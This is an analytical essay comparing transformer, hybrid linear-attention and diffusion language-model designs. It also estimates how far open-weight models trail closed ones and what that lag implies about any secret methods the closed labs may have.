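Large companies clearly don't confine their research to one design. But a paper takes few resources to produce, so it is weak evidence of how seriously a company takes the idea. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter per token, so the largest Titans model would have needed about 1.4×10²⁰ operations. That is 95 hours on a single H100, or $190 at $2 an hour. The project trained many such models, and their unusual memory probably used the chips less efficiently, but even a thousand runs at that price would cost under $200,000. GPT-4 used roughly 150,000 times as much computation as one run of the largest Titans model.

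A paper's author list is weak evidence of how much a lab spent on an idea. Titans has a student researcher as its first author, which suggests a modest project, but a paper doesn't name engineers who may have tried the idea in a larger model afterwards.

Publication dates also don't always show when a lab developed a method. Google's DiffusionGemma team developed its block-by-block method in an unpublished manuscript from June 2023. Other groups independently developed similar methods and published them in 2025, and Google released its open model in 2026. For about three years, the public record left out some of what Google knew about diffusion. The model Google released was weaker than the one it started from, so this gap doesn't imply that Google had a better system in reserve.

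Outsiders could tell how much effort a company puts into the alternatives only if it published the computation used in its largest training run for each type of design, along with that of its current flagship. A diffusion model or a Titans model trained from scratch with a tenth of the flagship's computation would be a serious candidate to replace it, while one trained with a hundred-thousandth would be a small speculative project. The company would also need to publish the total chip-hours and full-time staff for each line of research over a year, including failed and unpublished work, because many medium-sized experiments could add up to a large commitment without a single large run. Rounded percentages would be enough and would reveal very little about how any of the designs worked.

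## Which alternatives have worked in large open-weight models

Open-weight models provide some of the missing information about how much effort companies put into alternatives, because their layers are public and their size gives a rough idea of how much computation their training took. About three quarters of the layers in Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, are recurrent. If Moonshot trained K3 on as many tokens as DeepSeek used for its larger V4 model, the run took about 2×10²⁵ operations, as many as GPT-4's and far more than a speculative side project would use.

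A year earlier, the alternatives looked much weaker. *Challenging Quadratic Attention* (2025), a survey by Fichtl and colleagues, sorted the replacements for standard attention into more efficient forms of attention, recurrent networks, state-space models and hybrids. According to Dubach's *The Last Architecture Designed by Hand*, the survey found no non-transformer among the top ten models on any major benchmark. For closed models, such a count relies on what companies choose to disclose. The position of hybrids has changed most since then, and they depend on a form of linear attention that works better than the early ones did.

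### How a fixed-size memory works

Full attention keeps the key and value of every past token. Linear attention keeps one matrix *S* per head and adds each new token to it:

$$S_t = S_{t-1} + v_t k_t^{\top}, \qquad o_t = S_t q_t$$

The product of *v* and *k* is a grid of every number in the value multiplied by every number in the key. Multiplying *S* by a query *q* returns a sum of the stored values, each weighted by how well its key matches the query. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3* (2026) derives this from ordinary attention by removing the softmax, so the software can add up the key–value products once instead of comparing each query with every past key. *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier* gives the length of keys and values in K3's recurrent layers as 128, so *S* holds 128 × 128 = 16,384 numbers per head.

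For example, suppose keys have length 2 and values are single numbers, so *S* is a pair that starts at (0, 0). A text gives a door code, with key (1, 0) and value 5, and a floor number, with key (0, 1) and value 3. *S* becomes (5, 3), and the query (1, 0) returns 5. The text later gives a new door code, 8. Linear attention adds 8 to the stored 5, so *S* becomes (13, 3) and the same query returns 13 instead of 8.

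The delta rule fixes this by looking up the key before writing. The memory returns 5 and the new value is 8, so the rule adds only the difference, 3. *S* becomes (8, 3), the query returns the new code, and the floor number is unchanged. Titans corrects its memory in a similar way, but uses a small network as the memory instead of a single matrix.

Kimi Delta Attention (KDA), the linear attention in K3, combines the delta rule with gradual forgetting. Yu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *DASC*, give a one-line formula for the update, which is equivalent to these two steps:

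$$F_t = S_{t-1}\,\text{Diag}(\alpha_t), \qquad S_t = F_t + \beta_t\,(v_t - F_t k_t)\,k_t^{\top}$$

The first step fades the old memory. The second looks up the new key in the faded memory *F* and moves the value stored there towards the new value. The number *β*, between 0 and 1, sets how completely the new value replaces the old one. At 1 the door code changes from 5 to 8, and at 0.5 it changes to 6.5. The vector *α* sets a separate forgetting rate for each position in the key. With *α* = (1, 0.5) and *β* = 1, the memory (5, 3) first fades to (5, 1.5), and writing the new code then changes it to (8, 1.5). Gated DeltaNet, the design that Moonshot refined to make KDA, has only one rate per head, so the floor number can't fade without everything else in that head fading too.

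None of this gives the memory more room. Suppose the text adds a third item, with key (0.6, 0.8) and value 10, when *S* is (8, 3). The memory already returns 7.2 for that key, so the delta rule adds 2.8 times the key, and *S* becomes (9.68, 5.24). The memory now returns the third item correctly, but it returns 9.68 instead of 8 for the door code and 5.24 instead of 3 for the floor number. With two numbers per key, a head can store only two items that don't disturb each other, and with 128 numbers per key it can store 128. A model has many heads and layers, but their total capacity stays the same as a document grows, so at some length the layer has to blur or drop details.

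Any design whose computation grows more slowly than the square of the text's length also has a theoretical limit. Assuming a standard conjecture in complexity theory, *Fundamental Limitations on Subquadratic Alternatives to Transformers* (2024) proves that such designs can't solve certain document-similarity tasks that a transformer with one layer and one head can. One such task is finding the two most similar documents in a long list, which seems to require comparing nearly every pair. This limits a network made only of recurrent layers, but a hybrid can use its full-attention layers for the comparisons.

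### Recall and counting

Yu and colleagues tested what the full-attention and recurrent layers each contribute in two open-weight hybrids, Kimi Linear and Qwen3-Next, which use full attention in about a quarter of their layers. They gave each model a long text containing a single hidden fact, then erased part of what the model had stored before asking for the fact. Erasing the keys and values in the full-attention layers cut accuracy from 100% to zero, while erasing the recurrent memories instead lowered it by at most one percentage point.

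In this test, retrieval depended entirely on the attention layers, the minority that a transformer would also have. The recurrent memories mattered more in harder tasks, such as finding several items, combining information from across a text, or reasoning. They are useful, but they haven't replaced attention for retrieval, which is what people built it to do.

Recurrent layers are more useful when a model must keep track of something that changes, such as a count or the order of shuffled cards. *Complex KDA* (Siems, Grazzi and colleagues, 2026) shows that standard KDA has a weakness here too, because a single update can't rotate the contents of the memory. A layer needs rotation to count in cycles, as a clock hand does. The paper's fix is to let *α* go down to −1 and *β* up to 2. With *α* at (−1, 1), the first step of the update reflects the old memory as if in a mirror. With *β* at 2, the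 second step reflects it in another mirror, and two reflections make a rotation. If the key points at 45 degrees, each update turns the memory by 90 degrees, so four updates bring it back to where it began and the layer has counted to four.

In language tests of models with 1.3 billion parameters, each trained on 100 billion tokens, the altered version beat a transformer and several other recurrent designs but only matched ordinary KDA. The extra ability to count evidently doesn't help much with ordinary text at that size. Beating the transformer is encouraging for recurrent networks, but each of these models took only about 8×10²⁰ operations to train, roughly a four-hundredth of what GPT-3 took.

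### Hybrids against matched transformers

The best evidence that hybrids can replace transformers comes from experiments in which one developer trains both on the same data. Moonshot published the most thorough of these, *Kimi Linear* (Zhang, Lin et al., 2025), nine months before it released K3. The paper compares three mixture-of-experts models, each with 48 billion parameters (3 billion active) and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. One used full attention in every layer, in DeepSeek's version, which compresses keys and values. The other two used full attention in one layer out of four; one used Gated DeltaNet in the remaining layers, and the other used KDA.

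| Test (score, %) | Full attention | Gated DeltaNet hybrid | KDA hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 47.2 | 47.9 | 51.0 |
| BBH (reasoning) | 71.6 | 70.6 | 72.9 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 54.7 | 54.1 | 54.7 |
| EvalPlus (coding) | 59.5 | 63.1 | 60.2 |
| RULER (finding and combining details in 128,000 tokens) | 81.3 | 80.5 | 84.3 |
| Average of eight long-text tests | 52.2 | 51.2 | 54.5 |

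The KDA hybrid matched or beat full attention on every measure in the table, including long texts, where one would expect a fixed-size memory to hurt most. It trailed slightly on three of the eight individual long-text tests. The type of linear attention matters, since the Gated DeltaNet hybrid scored below the transformer on long texts. Moonshot also trained the transformer and the KDA hybrid with the same reinforcement learning in mathematics, and the hybrid improved faster.

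Moonshot was testing its own invention, the hybrid, but tuned its scaling experiments in the transformer's favor. The researchers searched for the best training settings for the transformer at five sizes, then gave the hybrid the same settings. The transformer still needed about 1.16 times as much computation as the hybrid to reach the same loss.

The Kimi Linear paper also reports tests of other proportions of KDA and full-attention layers in a smaller model. Perplexity on held-out text (lower is better) was 5.77 with full attention in every layer. It fell to 5.66 with one KDA layer for each attention layer and 5.65 with three, then rose to 5.70 with seven and 5.82 with fifteen. Replacing most of the attention layers can therefore improve a model, but the hybrid with attention in only one layer out of sixteen was worse than the transformer.

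Alibaba's Qwen team got a similar result with a different recurrent layer, Gated DeltaNet. *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026) compares three models with 25 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active, after 480 billion tokens of training. The transformer averaged 49.9% over nine tests, and the Gated DeltaNet hybrid averaged 53.8%. The hybrid scored higher on eight of the nine tests and slightly lower on EvalPlus.

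The team's third model weakens the case for recurrence a little. It replaced the same three quarters of the attention layers with local attention over the last 128 tokens, which has no long-term memory, and it averaged 51.2%. Up to a third of the hybrid's gain over the transformer might come from having fewer full-attention layers, whatever replaces them. The Qwen team warns that the comparison doesn't show which component causes each improvement.

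Each Moonshot model took about 2.5×10²² operations to train and each Alibaba model about 9×10²¹, by the usual rule of six operations per active parameter per token. These experiments are at the low end of the matched runs that could show whether labs have good reasons to stay with transformers, and at that scale the hybrids perform better. For runs a hundred or a thousand times larger, the evidence comes mainly from finished models, whose developers used different data and training methods.

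### Kimi K3

Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) announced a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, about 58 times as many as Kimi Linear. It uses 104 billion of them for each token and can take in a million tokens. Its 93 layers mostly repeat a pattern of three KDA layers followed by one full-attention layer. SemiAnalysis lists the last layer as full attention too, which makes 24 full-attention layers and 69 KDA layers.

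Only 24 of the 93 layers, or 26%, need a cache that grows with the text. If each of them stores about 1.15 KB per token, as a layer of DeepSeek-V3 does, a million tokens would take about 28 GB, compared with 107 GB if all 93 layers used full attention. In the Kimi Linear experiments, this kind of saving let the hybrid generate text up to six times as fast as the transformer at a million tokens, partly because smaller caches let a chip serve more requests at once.

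In practice the recurrent layers' memory use also grows, though slowly. Serving software avoids repeating work by keeping the results for text that many requests share, such as the earlier turns of a conversation. An attention cache makes this easy, because the entries for the first thousand tokens stay the same whatever comes next. A recurrent layer overwrites its memory at every token, so the software has to save copies along the way. SemiAnalysis reports that vLLM, a widely used serving program, saves one every 32,000 tokens and another at the end of each prompt. Yu and colleagues shrank these copies by a factor of 1.3 to 2.2 by leaving out the parts that fade quickly, with little loss of quality at conservative settings.

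Moonshot estimates that K3 has about 2.5 times the "scaling efficiency" of its predecessor, K2. It credits the gain to all of K3's structural changes together with better training and data recipes, so the figure doesn't isolate the effect of KDA. Besides KDA, K3 uses a smaller share of its experts for each token (16 of 896) and adds Attention Residuals, which let each layer draw selectively on earlier layers' outputs instead of receiving their running total.

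KDA probably accounts for only a modest part of the 2.5-fold gain. Its advantage in the earlier scaling experiments was 1.16 times, and SemiAnalysis gives 1.25 times for Attention Residuals. If the two gains multiply, they come to 1.45, which leaves a factor of about 1.7 for the other changes. Both figures come from smaller models and may have changed with size. KDA's main benefit is that it handles long texts with fewer computing resources and no loss of quality.

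At launch, Moonshot reported that K3 trailed Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol but beat the other models it tested. In October it announced K3.1 Pro, which it describes as K3 with much more post-training. Raschka found in *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* that the update also changed the architecture, keeping all 69 KDA layers but replacing the 24 full-attention layers with DeepSeek Sparse Attention. In these sparse layers, a small learned component called the indexer scores the earlier tokens, and the layer attends only to the 2,048 with the highest scores. The selection can change with each new token, so the model still has to store every past token. According to the Qwen team, the indexer's work still grows with the square of the text's length, though each score takes little compute.

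K3.1 Pro therefore has no layer of the kind that defined the original transformer, in which every token draws on all the earlier ones. It still performs very well. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that on October 23 the testing firm Artificial Analysis gave the model 55 points on its overall index, compared with 58 for Claude Opus 5.5 and 53 each for Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* gives it 65.7%, against 58.2% for GPT-6 Astra and 66.4% for Claude Opus 5.5. Much of this performance comes from the extra post-training, and closed labs have released newer models since, but a hybrid design evidently doesn't prevent a model from getting close to the frontier.

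### Why MiniMax turned back

MiniMax tried a hybrid at large scale, then switched to full attention. Its MiniMax-01 model, from January 2025, had 456 billion parameters and used linear attention in seven of every eight layers. The company built M1, a reasoning model, on MiniMax-01 that June. In October 2025 it released M2, which used full attention in every layer.

MiniMax's pretraining team explained the change in a post soon after M2 came out. When the team designed MiniMax-01, small hybrids had matched transformers on the standard tests of the time, but the larger model later proved clearly worse at complex multi-step reasoning. This fits Ye and colleagues' theoretical result that linear layers have difficulty applying functions in sequence. Linear attention also had practical problems. Its software was immature, its memory was sensitive to low-precision storage, and reusing shared text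 and drafting tokens with a helper model both needed more engineering. Full attention was the safer choice for a product that had to work soon.

Moonshot released Kimi Linear at almost the same time, and two differences between the designs may explain why the companies disagreed. MiniMax's linear attention faded old content but had no delta rule, so it couldn't look up and correct an existing entry. Moonshot tested Mamba-2, which has the same limitation, on three artificial tasks: reversing a string, recalling values for several keys, and tracking items added to and removed from stacks. Mamba-2 failed all three in small two-layer models, while Kimi Linear's KDA did best. MiniMax also used full attention in only one layer in eight, compared with one in four in Kimi Linear.

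Neither difference proves that K3 avoids the weakness MiniMax found. In Moonshot's test of layer ratios, a model with seven KDA layers for each attention layer still had lower perplexity than the transformer, so a designer who looked only at loss would have approved it. The Qwen team ran into a similar problem with positional encoding. Kimi Linear's attention layers have none and do better on long texts without it. When the Qwen team removed it from its own hybrid, it saw little difference during pretraining, but after post-training the model was much more likely to generate text endlessly. Matched pretraining runs are necessary evidence, but some faults appear only in a large or fully trained model.

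MiniMax has since moved away from full attention too, though it has not returned to recurrence so far. SemiAnalysis lists MiniMax M3 among the models that use sparse attention, which reduces computation while keeping each past token available for exact recall. MiniMax's post had predicted that attention methods needing less compute would become more attractive as text lengths grew faster than chips improved.

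### The leading open designs

Other developers have since adopted both KDA and sparse attention. Siems and colleagues cite recent models from Upstage, Z.ai and inclusionAI that use KDA, which Moonshot invented. SemiAnalysis lists sparse attention in Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and Xiaomi's MiMo V3, as well as in the DeepSeek and MiniMax models. Raschka notes that Z.ai's GLM-5.3-Flash combines KDA with sparse attention.

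Only Claude Opus 5.5 scored above K3.1 Pro on Artificial Analysis' index in October, so K3.1 Pro was the highest-ranked open model on the list.

| Model | Parameters (total / active) | How its layers draw on earlier text | Standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2.8 trillion / 104 billion | KDA in 69 layers, sparse attention in 24 | Second on the index on October 23, 2026 |
| Qwen3.8-2.4T | 2.4 trillion / 95 billion | Linear attention mixed with full attention | Below K3.1 Pro |
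| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion / 49 billion | Two kinds of compressed attention, no recurrent layers | Below K3.1 Pro |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra (Nvidia) | About 500 billion / 50 billion | Mostly Mamba-2 layers, with some attention layers | Below K3.1 Pro |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 397 billion / 17 billion | Gated DeltaNet in three of four layers, full attention in the fourth | Qwen's previous flagship |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 125 billion / 6 billion, plus 51 billion in lookup tables | Gated DeltaNet in three of four layers, sparse attention in the fourth | Beats Qwen3.5-397B on 8 of 14 tests of the base models |

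The table shows that several companies trusted recurrent layers enough to use them in their largest open models. The ranking doesn't show that hybrids are better than DeepSeek's design, because the companies also differ in data, reinforcement learning and budget. K3 also activates more than twice as many parameters per token as DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which could explain a lead by itself.

Qwen3.8-Flash-Next shows how these changes accumulate. The Qwen team pretrained it with full attention in every fourth layer, then replaced that with sparse attention that scores blocks of tokens instead of single tokens. At a million tokens, the model's attention operation runs 7.6 times as fast as full attention when reading a prompt and 4.9 times as fast when generating text. The model needed about a ninth of the training computation of Qwen3.5-397B and trailed it by at most 2.6 points on the six tests where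 it didn't score higher. But Qwen3.5-397B was already a hybrid, so the saving came from other changes and not from adopting recurrence.

### Models without attention, and diffusion models

Networks with no attention layers remain much smaller. Falcon Mamba, a pure state-space model that the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi released in 2024, has 7 billion parameters. The institute trained it on 5.8 trillion tokens, using about 2.5×10²³ operations, and reported that it beat Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B on average in standard tests. For its next generation, Falcon-H1, the institute combined attention with Mamba components, evidently because it thought a hybrid could do better.

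The other two main families, xLSTM and RWKV, have produced models of similar size. xLSTM is an updated LSTM developed by a group that includes Sepp Hochreiter, one of the LSTM's inventors, and its 2025 model has 7 billion parameters. RWKV, an open-source project, has trained recurrent models with up to about 14 billion. K3 has 200 times as many parameters as the largest RWKV model and, if the earlier estimate is right, took about 80 times as much computation to train as Falcon Mamba. The alternative models compete with small transformers of their own generation, so they are far behind the leading open models of 2026.

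Converting an existing transformer has produced larger attention-free models. In *RADLADS* (2025), Daniel Goldstein and colleagues replaced the attention layers of a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model with a variant of RWKV. They trained the new layers to imitate the old ones on fewer than a billion tokens, which cost under $2,000. The converted model scored close to the original on standard tests, so much of a model's knowledge doesn't depend on attention once the model has learned it. But the original transformer learned that knowledge, so the result is only weak evidence that a recurrent network could have learned as much from scratch. Short tests also would not reveal the loss of recall that Yu and colleagues produced by erasing the attention cache.

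Diffusion models are somewhat larger. LLaDA2.0-flash, which Ant Group released in late 2025, has 100 billion parameters, about 6 billion of them active. Its developers reported scores roughly equal to those of a conventional 30-billion-parameter Qwen model, which was a mid-sized release even then. K3 has 28 times as many parameters as LLaDA2.0-flash. Like DiffusionGemma, LLaDA2.0-flash began as an ordinary language model and keeps the transformer's layers, so it too is weak evidence of what a company could achieve by pretraining a diffusion model from scratch with K3's budget.

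### Which departures can compete

Transformers with modified components are easily competitive, since sparse or compressed attention is now common among the best open models. Hybrids are competitive too, and the evidence for them is unusually good. Two companies found them better than matched transformers at moderate size, and K3.1 Pro came within three points of the best closed model in October. MiniMax's experience is a reason to doubt that every hybrid works, especially one with less attention and a cruder memory. Attention-free networks and models with a different training goal have not yet competed at this level. That may partly reflect how little money developers have put into them, but there are also theoretical and experimental reasons to expect attention-free networks to have poor recall.

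Moonshot could test whether large models need attention by pretraining K3 again with KDA in all 93 layers, using the same data and amount of computation, and comparing it with the original on ordinary tasks and on recalling many separate details from a million tokens. If the new version matched the original on both, attention would no longer look essential at any scale. The run would cost about $28 million at the chip prices assumed earlier, but a first version at the size of Kimi Linear would cost about $35,000. Moonshot's results suggest that the version without attention would do worse, since perplexity rose steadily as the share of attention layers fell below a quarter.

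## How close open-weight models are to closed ones, and what that says about secret methods

Kimi K3.1 Pro came close to the best closed models using published designs, so closed labs probably have no secret design that is far better. They could still have a very different one, because a network that performs about as well as a transformer would leave the same gap between open and closed models.

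The inference holds only if benchmark scores reflect real ability, the closed models that outsiders test are close to the best the labs have, and open developers reached their scores without much help from closed models. Closed labs must also have used at least as much computation as open developers. A closed lab that reached the same score with a fiftieth of the computation would have far better methods, and nobody could tell from the score.

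### The lag in months

The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). From January 1 to May 28, 2026, the best open-weight model was on average four months and 8 ECI points (90% confidence interval: 7 to 11) behind the best closed one. In October 2025, Epoch AI had reported an average gap of three months and 7 points.

To find the lag on a given day, Epoch takes the best open model and looks for the most recent date on which the leading closed model was not significantly better. It recalculates the index many times from resampled benchmark results, and counts the open model as having caught up if it scores higher at least 5% of the time. This rule favors open models. Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 when it came out in April 2026, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released five months earlier, scored 153.5. But K2.6's interval runs from 148 to 159,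 so the two could count as level under the rule. If Epoch required the open model to have the higher score, the average lag would be six months.

The frontier's rate of progress also points to a longer lag. According to Epoch AI, the top ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so an 8-point gap equals almost seven months of progress. Six or seven months is probably a fairer estimate of the lag in early 2026 than four.

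More recent figures are a little better for open models. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives a gap of 5 ECI points on September 1, or just over four months at that rate. Mozilla also used the evaluator METR's data on the length of tasks models can complete to estimate a lag of 4.4 months. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the closed frontier on December 3, and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind. Such lags are counted from the date when closed models first reached the open model's score, so the flagships that closed labs released in November, such as Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, don't lengthen them, however far ahead those models are.

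Open models trail further in some specialised areas. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a lag of 6 to 7 months in cyber capabilities in October 2026, when the best open model was GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai. On a test of reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture, the lag was about 7 months.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the previous version, GLM-5.2, which came out in June. On narrow cyber tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, but on longer simulated attacks it did only as well as Opus 4.5, released the previous November. AISI therefore put the lag at 4 to 7 months, down from the 6 to 10 months it had found in earlier internal tests. CAISI, AISI's American counterpart, judged GLM-5.2 still significantly less capable than the strongest closed US models.

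### Tests that developers can't see

The gap grows when developers have no access to the test. On October 27, 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) changed its index so that 60% of it relies on private questions or withheld answers. Four days earlier, under the old version, Kimi K3.1 Pro had trailed Claude Opus 5.5 by 3 points. Under the new version, K3.1 Pro scored 46 and Opus 5.5 scored 58, a gap of 12 points. The revision also added new coding and science tasks, so privacy may not explain the whole change. Moonshot had not yet released K3.1 Pro's parameters, and the best models that people could download scored even lower.

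*How far behind are open models* (2026), which compared open and closed models on 17 benchmarks, found a similar pattern. It measured the time between a closed model first passing a given score and an open model doing so. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview passed several thresholds in September 2024 and DeepSeek-R1 passed them in January 2025, a lag of 4.3 months. Based on about 110 such comparisons, it estimated the current lag at 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months on private ones. The lag had been smallest around the release of R1 and had grown since.

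Some of that difference may come from the testing rather than the models. Testers often run open models through outside hosting companies to keep their questions private, and a faulty setup can lower a model's score. OpenAI also had access to material from FrontierMath, one of the private benchmarks, and this may have raised the scores of closed models.

Surge AI's *DAYJOB*, a test of tax work, shows a much wider gap. Claude Sonnet 5.5 passes 10.8% of attempts, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1.2%, GLM-5.3 0.4% and Kimi K3 none. But an attempt has to meet 95% of the marking criteria to pass, and a strict pass mark magnifies small differences. If a job has 40 steps and all must be right, a model that gets each step right 95% of the time finishes 13% of jobs, while one that gets each right 90% of the time finishes 1.5%. Closed models also vary widely on this test, with GPT-6 Astra at 4.8% and Gemini 3.8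 Flash at 0.8%.

The most likely reason open models lag further behind on private tests than on public ones is that open developers tune their models more heavily to public benchmarks, as Epoch suspects. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that this is easy, since a developer can build reinforcement-learning tasks that closely mimic the benchmark's. Kimi K3 beat Claude Fable 5 on their own mix of tests, but they still preferred Fable for daily work. In *Open models in perpetual catch-up*, Lambert (2026), who develops open models, expects the best of them to stay 6 to 9 months behind closed ones. When inferring what methods closed labs might have, it is safer to assume a gap of eight or nine months than four.

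### What a lag is worth in computation

We have to convert the lag into computation before we can infer anything about methods from it. Suppose, for illustration, that training computation multiplied by compute efficiency grows tenfold a year at the frontier. A lag of *m* months then corresponds to a factor of 10^(*m*/12), which is 2.2 for four months and 5.6 for nine. Better methods and more training computation both contribute to that factor. If the closed model used twice as much computation as the open one, better methods account for a factor of only 1.1 in a four-month lag.

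The tenfold rate is an assumption, and a faster rate would leave more room for secret methods. At a hundredfold a year, a four-month lag would equal a factor of 4.6. If progress sped up in 2026, as OpenAI's pretraining loss suggests, the same lag means a larger difference now than in 2025.

Labs also finish models before they release them. According to Cloutier and colleagues, OpenAI finished training GPT-4 218 days before its release. They assume for the sake of argument that Anthropic finished training its Mythos model in mid-February 2026, which would be 114 days before it released Fable. Adding 114 days to a four-month lag raises the factor from 2.2 to 4.4. Open developers also take time to release their models, so only the difference between the two delays should count. But the comparison leaves out any model that a lab never releases.

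The estimates of training computation are the weakest part of the calculation, since closed labs rarely publish the figures. Epoch estimates that training GPT-5, released in August 2025, took 6.6×10²⁵ operations, but labels the figure speculative. It is more confident in its estimate of 5.8×10²⁴ for Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026. On the ECI, K2.5 scored 148.2 and GPT-5 scored 150.0. If both estimates are right, Moonshot came within two points of GPT-5 less than six months later, with about an eleventh of the computation. That would be evidence against OpenAI having a far better secret design, which should have let it reach a similar score with less computation than Moonshot.

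Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examines how labs with a tenth of the computation might keep up with richer ones. Epoch doubts that the poorer labs invent better methods faster, because most of a lab's computation goes on experiments and richer labs can run more of them. OpenAI and Anthropic also pay early-career researchers about twice as much as DeepSeek does, even after adjusting for living costs. Epoch thinks it more plausible that the poorer labs benefit from learning from the richer labs' models.

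### Training on closed models' outputs

A developer can ask a strong closed model many questions and train its own model on the answers. People usually call this distillation, although the term originally meant training on the stronger model's full probabilities, not just its text. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on Claude's answers in this way. MiniMax allegedly had at least 10 million exchanges with Claude. At around 10,000 tokens each, those would come to 100 billion tokens, while DeepSeek needed only about 4 billion to pass on R1's reasoning to smaller models.

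The benefit of distillation is hard to measure. When DeepSeek trained Qwen models on R1's outputs, the saving in pretraining computation was several-fold on a science test and a hundredfold or more on a mathematics test. It was probably smaller across a wider range of tasks. Olmo 3, an open model, beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens, but distillation was only one part of its training. Epoch tentatively guesses that distillation reduces the computation needed several-fold, which is less than the tenfold reduction needed to close the computation gap. Distillation also doesn't fully transfer a large model's abilities to a small one. On the AIME mathematics test, R1 scored 79.8%, a 32-billion-parameter model distilled from it scored 72.6%, and a 1.5-billion-parameter one scored 28.9%.

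Distillation may matter less than it used to because, as Lambert notes, reinforcement learning relies more on a model's own attempts at tasks than on a teacher's answers. In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz believes that Claude's outputs clearly contributed to K3 but explain nowhere near all of its performance.

Any such help makes the open developer's methods look better than they are. If *R* is the closed model's training computation divided by the open model's, and *D* is the boost that the open model got from closed models' outputs, the closed lab's private advantage in compute efficiency is

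$$A = \frac{10^{m/12}\cdot D}{R}$$

The table works this out for some invented cases.

| Lag | Closed model's computation, relative to the open model's | Boost from closed models' outputs | Private advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | Equal | None | 2.2 |
| 4 months | 2 times | None | 1.1 |
| 4 months | 2 times | 3 times | 3.2 |
| 9 months | 2 times | 3 times | 8.4 |
| 9 months | 10 times | 3 times | 1.7 |
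| 9 months | Half | 3 times | 34 |

Benchmark results alone can't show how much of closed labs' nine-month lead comes from secret methods, because that depends on how much computation the labs use. If they use ten times as much as open-weight developers, they would need hardly any secret methods to get that lead, but if they use half as much, their methods would have to be 34 times as efficient.

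### The "secret sauce" study

One way to reduce the dependence on any single budget is to study many models together. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, used 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. The three MIT researchers fitted this equation to the models' scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test:

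$$\ln\frac{y_i}{1-y_i} = \beta_0 + \beta_c \log_{10} C_i + \delta_t + \nu_j + \varepsilon_i$$

*y* is the score of model *i*, and *C* is its training computation. *δ* is a bonus shared by all models of the same period, *ν* is a bonus for the company that made the model, and *ε* is whatever the other terms don't explain. The logarithm on the left keeps predicted scores between 0 and 100%.

Multiplying computation by 10 raised the left side of the equation by 0.79, so a bonus of *b* has the same effect as multiplying computation by 10^(*b*/0.79). Relative to small developers, DeepSeek's company bonus of 0.28 was equivalent to 2.3 times as much computation, and Microsoft's 1.41 to about 60 times as much.

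Company effects explained 14% to 18% of the differences in performance. At the frontier, computation explained 80% to 90% of performance. The best model was Llama 2 70B in the first period and GPT-4.5 in the last, and the equation's measure of performance rose by 2.5 between them. More computation added 2.9, progress shared across the field added 0.7 and company effects added 0.3, while the term specific to GPT-4.5 subtracted 1.3. The shared progress was equivalent to a 7.5-fold increase in computation over the period, while the best model's computation grew about 5,000-fold.

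Microsoft and Nvidia had the largest company advantages, about 60 times. By the same formula, OpenAI's comes to about 10 times and Anthropic's to about 9, but both estimates are too uncertain to distinguish from no advantage. From these estimates, the leading closed labs don't appear to have had a hugely better design. The study also defines "secret sauce" broadly enough to include good datasets and teacher models, so a company could show a large advantage by training on another company's outputs.

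The result is imperfect evidence about today's labs. The computation figures for large closed models are outsiders' estimates. The estimate for GPT-4.5 is about 4×10²⁷ operations, 60 times Epoch's figure for GPT-5. If GPT-4.5 actually used a tenth of its estimate, and the rest of the equation stayed the same, computation's contribution would fall from 2.9 to 2.1. Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis without the models that relied on these estimates and still found that scale dominated. They also excluded reasoning models, because they had no data on the computation those models use when answering.

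More importantly for secret designs, the equation gives each company a single bonus for the whole period. If OpenAI had introduced a new architecture in one late model, most of the benefit would have gone into that model's own term rather than the company's bonus. Among models from the major developers, one at the 90th percentile used computation 41 times as efficiently as one at the 10th, after allowing for company and date. That difference is large enough that it could include the effects of secret methods that a company average would hide.

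### How long a method stays secret

Closed labs may be finding better methods even if the gap is small, because they may lose exclusive use of those methods within months. This is roughly what happened with reasoning models. OpenAI released o1-preview, which it had trained to reason at length before answering, on September 12, 2024. DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight reasoning model, four months later.

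In SemiAnalysis's tests, R1 started 12.1 points behind o1-preview, and an updated version closed the gap in May 2025, 8.5 months after o1-preview's release. Open models caught up sooner once coding agents became the main area of competition. Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months, and GLM-5.2 passed GPT-5.2 after six months. Cloutier and colleagues conclude that catch-up time has halved with each generation.

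That trend depends on the tests used. On WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, open models had still not matched o1 after 11 months, according to *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* (2025). Open-model developers had copied the idea of a reasoning model well before their models could match o1's performance on unfamiliar problems.

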